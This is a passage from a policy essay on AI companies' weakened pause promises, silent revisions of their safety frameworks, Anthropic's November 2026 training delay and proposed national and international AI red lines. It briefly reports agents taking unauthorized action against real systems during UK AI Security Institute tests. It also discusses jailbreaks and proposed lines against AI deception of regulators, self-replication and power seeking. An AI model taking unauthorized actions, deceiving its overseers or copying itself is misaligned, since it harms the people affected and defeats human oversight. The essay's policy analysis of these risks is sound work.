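The numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumption that the race would go just as fast without Anthropic. Many critics think it would be slower. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the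 field".

Nolan reports that in November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, said in a published statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns.

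Dave Karpf, who collected the failed predictions about human cloning, questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He notes that the company asking everyone to slow down was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. This objection doesn't depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity, since even a sincere chief executive with investors is a poor choice to police the industry.

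### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, although they assessed its framework before version 3.0. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

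Most companies' promises to pause used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when a company has broken such a promise. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involved judgement.

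Stelling and colleagues also compared the old and new frameworks of the two companies that revised theirs during the study. They concluded that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a weaker promise from a sensible update unless companies listed and explained their changes. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rates. The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but gave only "historical rates" as the baseline. DeepMind also removed its list of what it would use to monitor models after release.

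### Measuring silent revision

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute quantified this kind of comparison. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that Zhu could find, and anything each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had at least two versions. From those companies' frameworks, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including ones that appeared only in the later version.

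A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Changing "will" to "may" was material, for example, but rewording that kept the obligation equally strong was not. Zhu then asked what someone would learn by reading only the company's own account of the revision.

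- A change was announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A statement about a whole group of commitments was enough if it gave the direction.
- It was partially announced if the account pointed to the commitment or its group without giving the direction or substance.
- It was silent if the account did not identify even the group.

Companies had published an account of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The unannounced share is 64% on the strict reading, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, and 30% on the lenient reading, which does not.

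These examples show the range:

| Company and year of revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause scaling or delay deployment if safety procedures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce interim risk | Nothing on this change |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Keep enabling outside research and government access for testing | Outside evaluation at the company's discretion | Nothing on this change |
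| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold with a numerical example (2x) | Threshold without a number | That it had "sharpened" its capability levels |
| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Deploy it if mitigations reduce the risk enough | The change and its direction |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | That it was "adjusting" the schedule |
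| xAI, 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a named test | Apply unspecified criteria for acceptable risk | No account at all |

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to just under half if 173 newly added commitments are included. The 75% figure is therefore a better measure of what happened to old promises than of whether a whole framework became stricter or looser.

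On the strict reading, 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one, and the gap appeared in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Companies were about as likely to mention the general subject of the change in both cases, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger.

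Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where specialisation kept any one part of NASA from seeing the whole problem. The people who write a list of changes may likewise record only the changes they intended. That would explain why the accounts are patchy, but not why weakenings are harder to spot. The second explanation, that organisations tend to show outsiders what reflects well on them, would account for this. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

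Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, documents that mark every edit, and it did so for five of its seven revisions. The redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes from version 3.0, while Anthropic's prose accounts left two of them unclear or unmentioned. But Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. Of that version's 86 material changes, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic's account never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A revision that openly repeals a promise can therefore also quietly weaken many others.

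### How far to trust the numbers

A Claude model did the first pass of coding under written rules, and Claude models also did the repeat runs and second opinions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and nobody else checked the coding by hand. Zhu had also written the rules and had a hypothesis about the result.

The models agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it was a weakening, but much less on whether a company had announced it fully or only partially. Two more Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes on a standard measure of agreement, below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions. The lenient figure depends instead on the boundary between silent and partially announced changes. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because 80 changes moved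 from silent to partially announced. The strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%.

The study also has only eight pairs with an account and no comparison with other industries, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high. The count gives every commitment the same weight, so losing a promise to pause training counts the same as holding a review once a year instead of twice. The direction of change is the most robust result, since no single company accounts for it. When Zhu left out each company in turn, the share of weakenings stayed between 67% and 78%.

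Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Existing rules in California and the European Union call for companies to justify or explain a revision, which a company can do in general terms without identifying each change. Listing the changes would take little work, since a company already knows what it has edited. Companies could still weaken their promises, but outsiders would be able to see the changes and dispute them. Companies would also have to keep old versions available. Anthropic's separate compliance framework includes a list of changes covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

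### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced a pause on November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its unilateral pause commitments. Amodei's essay and press coverage of it describe three measures.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values) and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision.

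*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI self-improvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

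Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These reassignments may matter more than the dates, because a delay helps only if people use the time.

Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and says this is probably a slight underestimate. The estimate is so much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research.

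The group expects more from the waiting period, provided it continues as AI takes over more of the research. A 14-day wait would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal minimum that Amodei proposed would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for the arrival of superintelligence, which a 14-day wait would delay by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results are not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the model's estimates are very uncertain.

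The delay also had purposes other than slowing capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worth more than three days. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and says the new offer amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

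### Voluntary and binding delays

The November delay is good evidence that a leading company can postpone a major training run when it chooses to. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's price is weak evidence of what a delay costs, especially for a company that had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, but it does count against the idea that any delay would be commercially ruinous.

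Anthropic's pause is much weaker evidence that a company would obey a binding limit. Anthropic chose the date, the length and the standard for resuming, and could consider its own costs when making each choice. A binding limit matters when a company has a model ready and does not want to wait. The scientists who ended the recombinant DNA halt in 1975 were mostly waiting to resume work themselves. In Anthropic's case, a single company decides whether it has made enough progress to resume.

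The delay also had little to do with the company's written promises. The version 3.0 clause on delay applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, but Amodei says rivals are usually only months behind. So Anthropic seems to have gone beyond what the clause required. This is to its credit, but it also means that outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy and cannot use it to predict the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made this complaint about earlier temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that "we need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

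Even a delay this simple is hard to verify. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from the ordinary gap after a training run, when a company moves its computers to the later stages of training. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. A better answer is embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access, whom Anthropic has begun to let in. Amodei (2026), in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing. They could confirm that a training run has not started. The 14-day wait would be harder to check, because someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities.

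Anthropic's delay also does not bind its competitors. The flu researchers' 2012 halt involved only a few laboratories, which stopped together. Amodei himself holds that wider pacing needs coordination between companies, and that some forms of it are legally difficult without government support. Many people in the industry seem to agree. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

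A binding rule would remove the strongest excuse for weakening a promise, which is that rivals have not made the same one. It would also apply to companies that have never volunteered to pause, and Anthropic's behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act. A more informative test of Anthropic may come in January, if the security work is unfinished and a competitor has released something better.

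## Proposed international and national red lines for AI

Only governments can set limits that bind every AI developer, including the ones that never promised to pause. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed many such limits, from bans on particular uses of AI to a cap on the computing power used to train a model. As of early December 2026, most of the red lines with legal force concern uses of AI, while those on its most dangerous abilities are mainly appeals, drafts and non-binding guidance.

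### Capabilities, behaviours and uses

A red line can forbid a use, a behaviour or a capability. For example, a use line forbids people from using AI to design a biological weapon. A behaviour line requires the AI system to refuse to help design one, however someone words the request. A capability line forbids companies from building or releasing a system that could help, even if it normally refuses.

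Regulators can enforce a red line on how AI is used much as they enforce other laws, by investigating what people did. They may investigate after the harm has occurred, but they know what conduct to look for.

Behaviour lines are harder to check because no number of good answers proves that a system will always comply, although a single recorded violation proves a breach. People also search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a system's safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* therefore argues that measuring an average error rate is not enough, because a system has to withstand essentially every input, including those meant to trick it.

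Bans on capabilities are the hardest to check. Testers can show that a system has a capability, but a failed test doesn't show that it lacks one, since a better prompt or extra tools might bring it out. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a company could break a ban on creating a capability before anyone had a model to test.

Experts also disagree on how to turn test results into an estimate of danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists and found no consensus on the best methods. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for general-purpose AI, because it works in open-ended settings.

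Capability lines have one large advantage over use bans because a regulator can apply them before a model is released, whereas a use ban takes effect only once someone has misused the system. Much of the work on red lines is therefore a search for an easily measured proxy for a dangerous capability.

### The Beijing statement

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, proposed five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets them out:

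- **Replication or improvement:** no system should have the ability to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The line also covers building new systems that are at least as capable.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons:** no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
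- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid capabilities, while the power-seeking line forbids a behaviour. The weapons line forbids an effect on what people can do, which a regulator would have to check by testing the system's capabilities. The deception line protects the other four, because tests are of little use if a system can hide what it can do.

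Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave a lot to judgement. The replication line is clearer, but a company whose models do most of the work of building their successors would still comply with it as long as people approved and helped. The statement does not specify how much help is enough.

AI agents may already be near or past the red line on cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Whether those agents crossed the line depends on how much damage they were able to do, which is hard to establish without allowing the damage to happen.

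The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines.

### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, called in September 2025 for an agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its signatories include Nobel laureates, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

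The campaign does not endorse a particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples of lines on uses would prohibit:

- giving AI nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions
- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human
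- AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with children
- manipulating large populations with systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts.

The campaign calls its other examples lines on behaviours, although it defines behaviours as what AI systems "can do" and so includes capabilities. They would prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
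- deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation
- systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

Part of the cyberattack example covers systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Under that test, the same model could be illegal one year and legal the next because companies installed updates faster.

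Governments have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for. The campaign's plan was always more modest than its headline demand. It hoped that by the end of 2026 there would be a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement from willing governments launching them. Either would start work on a treaty but would not impose enforceable limits. The campaign has met diplomats from more than twenty countries and reports that the same six concerns came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

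The campaign cites the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, among other precedents, to show that agreement is possible. The declaration is a poor example because it was a non-binding substitute for a failed treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a much better one because it has its own inspection body, which has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

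### A treaty based on computing power

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went further, writing a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks.

The draft treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft creates a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research rests on a similar presumption about when the primitive streak appears.

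The treaty's limits depend on the number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved techniques |
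| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

A second rule would make these limits enforceable. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and almost two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could break the main limit only very slowly.

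Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. They chose to limit computing power instead because people can count it in advance and because more of it has generally produced more capable models. The main limit is deliberately low, at a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk and a hundredth of the level that defines a "frontier model" in California law. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had already used about three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much computing power.

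A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could train a model within the limit that would once have needed nine times as much computation. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. These restrictions are much less simple than the numerical limit, because officials would have to decide which work "materially" advances superintelligence and could move the boundary as the field changed.

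The treaty's technical body could make exceptions to allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, though either the United States or China could veto them.

Another problem is that the draft mainly controls the training of models, not what people do with finished ones. It states that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic delays using its new models for research because of how much they might speed it up. The draft also warns that acting later would require more invasive controls.

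### What governments already prohibit

The European Union's AI Act contains binding prohibitions, mainly on uses of AI. The banned practices include subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, scraping facial images, using biometric data to infer political opinions, and some kinds of real-time biometric identification. Most of the bans apply only under stated conditions. The Act also excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

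Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for similar rules in places that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and pending bills up to July 30, 2026, and found 127 prohibitions:

| What the rule forbids | Number |
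|---|---|
| A use | 90 |
| A capability | 24 |
| A harmful outcome | 13 |

About half the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. No prohibition specifies the capability level at which it takes effect. The survey found one prohibition concerning weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities, but it excluded defence and national security rules, which might contain some.

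Detection is also a weak point. In 56% of cases, the text specifies no way to detect a breach. Where it does, it usually relies on the regulated organisation to monitor itself. Absolute bans lack a detection method more often than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 specifying none. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing, while conditional bans are more often part of regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

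Even governments worried about the same danger have written very different rules. On loss of control, for example, the United Arab Emirates' ethics principles say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a way to switch systems off. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when developers should not proceed. Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice gives negotiators little to build on for the most severe risks. One of the researchers is from The Future Society, which helps run the Global Call, so the finding does not come from opponents of red lines.

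### The United Nations

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He spoke in Barbados at the end of an AI safety summit, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

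This is a request for risk management, not a list of prohibitions, and governments could meet it without forbidding any capability. The next day, Guterres was more categorical about weapons. He told the Security Council that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he again asked for urgent talks on a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

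Governments had moved partway towards that three days earlier. At a UN conference in Geneva on November 21, they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text. Governments have not yet decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the talks succeed, they could produce an international red line on one use of AI, but it would not restrict which models companies may build.

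### What the US government could block

Three proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by December 4, 2026. They differ in how far the power to block would reach:

- The FRONTIER Act would let a new regulator block models it found dangerous, but would set no binding federal safety standards.
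- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so a release would be blocked by default.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

These proposals are closer to licensing than to bright lines, because an official would judge each model. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth could become bright lines if the government expressed them as numbers.

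The executive branch has already tried to stop one kind of AI research without a new law. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

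It is unclear whether all the companies complied. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 5 did not announce a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The two companies said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and saw no immediate threat to the public. They defended the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are restricting access to the research and will move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027.

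Virologists also defend gain-of-function research by arguing that studying a threat helps people prepare for it. The argument is more convincing for encryption, because people who are warned can switch to replacement standards that already exist and that the newly found weaknesses do not affect.

Like the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments, the request had no known legal penalty. But Berg's group had published its terms and reasons, while the government and the companies kept this request private for months, so outsiders could not judge whether anyone had kept to it. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". It may stop a dangerous release, but companies cannot plan around an unpublished limit, and the public cannot tell when officials have relaxed it.

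### Vagueness, rivalry and lost benefits

Critics of red lines object that many are too vague to enforce. For example, it is unclear whether a ban on power seeking would stop a system from writing a persuasive reply or asking for a faster computer to finish its task. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* responds that regulators can identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrow the grey area between them. It suggests defining power seeking as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which still seems to cover asking for a faster computer. The method looks more promising for self-replication, because inspectors can look for a copy.

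Developers may be unable to prove compliance with even a precise line. The same essay concedes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot. It argues that safety requirements should depend on what people need protection from, not on what companies can manage, as with nuclear plants. This principle is reasonable, but it means that strict behaviour lines could amount to a ban on today's leading models. Supporters who present red lines as a minimum that everyone can accept should be clearer about this.

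Rivalry between states is a more serious obstacle. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. They also cite researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, who expect meaningful coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis.

Supporters reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents also agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but neither country had to give up a commercial lead to do so. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. They rely on inspection because each side will suspect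 the other of hiding chips.

The comparison Scher and colleagues draw with nuclear weapons shows how demanding an AI treaty would be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. A treaty that limits a danger to a few countries can still be a success. But if a single superintelligence anywhere could be catastrophic, as Scher and colleagues believe, the AI treaty would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

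The last objection is that strict limits would give up large benefits. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, possibly for decades. They answer that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. The argument depends heavily on that estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller, or that a halt would not reduce it much, could reasonably prefer narrower red lines on weapons and surveillance.

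Inspectors would also need intrusive powers to track chips and interview researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer. But a government might misuse the inspection powers and still fail to stop the race.

### Tests and legal force

| Line or proposal | What it targets | Test | Legal force, December 2026 |
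|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Mostly capabilities, one behaviour | None agreed; human approval is the clearest element | None |
| Global Call | Uses, behaviours and capabilities | Left to negotiators | None |
| 2025 draft treaty | Capability, through computing power | More than 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, 10²³ for further training | None |
| EU AI Act prohibitions | Mainly uses | What an organisation does with the system, often under stated conditions | Binding in the EU, with military and security exclusions |
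| US–China position on nuclear weapons | Use | Whether a human makes the decision | Political agreement between leaders |
| Geneva rules on autonomous weapons | Use | Not yet written | Undecided |
| Secretary-General's framework | Risk management in general | Not yet written | None; an appeal to governments |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models | Regulator's evaluation | None; a bill |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Government approval | None; a bill |
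| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models and growth in capabilities | Regulator's evaluation and any growth limit it sets | None; a discussion draft |
| Cryptography request | Research that could create a capability | None published | A request, with no known penalty |

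## Why some bans held and others eroded

The table puts the same five questions to each ban. The verdicts describe the position in early December 2026.

| | Reproductive cloning | 14-day limit | Heritable editing | Gain-of-function research | Company pause promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Creating a baby with an existing person's nuclear DNA | Growing an embryo past day 14 or the primitive streak | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | US federal money for work with a "substantial risk" of certain dangerous outcomes | Training or releasing a model past a capability threshold before safeguards are ready |
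| Whom does it bind? | Everyone in countries with a ban, but not in many US states | Everyone in Britain; in the US, mostly people who follow guidelines | Everyone in countries with a ban; in the US, anyone who needs permission for a trial | Laboratories that take the money, at home or abroad | The company that made the promise |
| Who can change it? | Legislatures | Parliament in Britain; professional bodies for guidelines | Legislatures; the US Congress every year | The US executive branch | The company |
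| Who wants to cross the line? | Very few people | Embryo researchers, especially since 2016 | Start-ups, their investors and some parents | Some virologists | The company and its investors |
| How would anyone notice? | A DNA test, if outsiders can find the family | Licences, records and inspections | Mostly through an announcement or a leak | Scientists' own declarations, with audits under the 2026 policy | The company's own tests and statements |
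| Verdict | Held, but hardly tested | Held in British law; dropped from the main professional guidelines | Breached in 2018, stronger in law since | Loosened in 2017, then tightened | Weakened at several companies; Anthropic repealed its unilateral pause |

The cloning ban and the 14-day limit have no confirmed breaches, but for most of their history no laboratory could have broken either rule. The other three rules restricted things that people could do or expected to do soon, and people have broken, rewritten or withdrawn each of them. Several theories could explain this pattern, and they make different predictions about which bans last.

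### Natural stopping places

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how rivals settle on a limit when neither can impose one. He gives the example of an army in retreat. Both commanders would rather settle than fight on, and each knows this about the other, so the army can hold a position only if both sides expect it to stay there. They have a reason to expect that if the army stops at a river, but not if it stops in an open field. Similarly, someone haggling over a share of money who drops from 60% to 50% can plausibly refuse to go lower, but at 49% the other side will expect more concessions.

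Schelling calls these stopping places focal points. A focal point has to be conspicuous and different in kind from the alternatives, though it doesn't have to be fair. Anyone who wants to move it then faces the question "If not here, where?" Armies did not use poison gas in the Second World War, and Schelling doubts that they could have settled on any other limit without talking. "No gas" was simple because it avoided the questions of how much gas to allow, where and against whom.

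*An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling, 2005) applies the idea to nuclear weapons, which no country had used in war since 1945. By about 1960, engineers could make nuclear bombs less powerful than the largest conventional ones, but governments still treated all nuclear weapons as a separate category. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had called this a "false distinction" in 1953 and wanted to break it down, but it grew stronger over time. In 1964, President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the bomb, and Schelling thinks those years had become an investment that a president would hesitate to throw away.

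If Schelling is right, a limit that differs in kind from nearby alternatives should outlast one that is a matter of degree, and should grow firmer the longer people observe it. Much of the table fits this prediction. Whether an embryo came from cloning and whether a genetic change passes to descendants are yes-or-no questions. The phrases that caused trouble in virus policy and AI safety frameworks, such as "reasonably anticipated" and "substantially", describe degrees.

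The 14-day limit is a less obvious focal point, because an embryo develops continuously. Policymakers chose the limit as a compromise, according to an analysis reported in The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a Line in the Sand Limiting Human Embryo Research*. On Schelling's account, this doesn't weaken the limit, because a focal point can be arbitrary as long as everyone recognises it.

The law professor Henry Greely made a version of Schelling's argument in 2016. He could see no "politically, or, for most people, morally acceptable line after 14 days", in a passage quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*. Even people who want to move the limit are looking for a natural place to put it. Supporters of a 28-day limit have since argued that the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, provides "a clear stopping point",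 in a *Nature* article quoted by *Weekly reads*, a post on a stem cell blog.

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause fits the theory badly. Pausing is different in kind from not pausing, but the company weakened the promise after a year and later withdrew it. The likely reason is that Schelling's limits hold between rivals, each of whom fears what the other will do if the limit is broken. A company that promises to pause, with no other party to the agreement, will face criticism if it breaks the promise but no retaliation from a rival.

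A rule's age probably adds much less to its strength if nobody could have broken the rule during those years. The 14-day limit was 26 years old when laboratories first came close to it, and calls to change it began within months. Johnson's 19 years did strengthen the rule against using the bomb, because there had been real occasions to use it.

Schelling also wondered whether a tradition could recover after being broken. If the United States had used nuclear weapons in Korea, people might have become even more opposed to using them again, or they might have learned that the weapons were useful. Governments reacted to He Jiankui's experiment with strong opposition, but the experiment was reckless and gave the children no clear benefit. If gene editing had plainly spared the children a terrible disease, the experiment might have weakened the ban instead.

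### Slippery slopes

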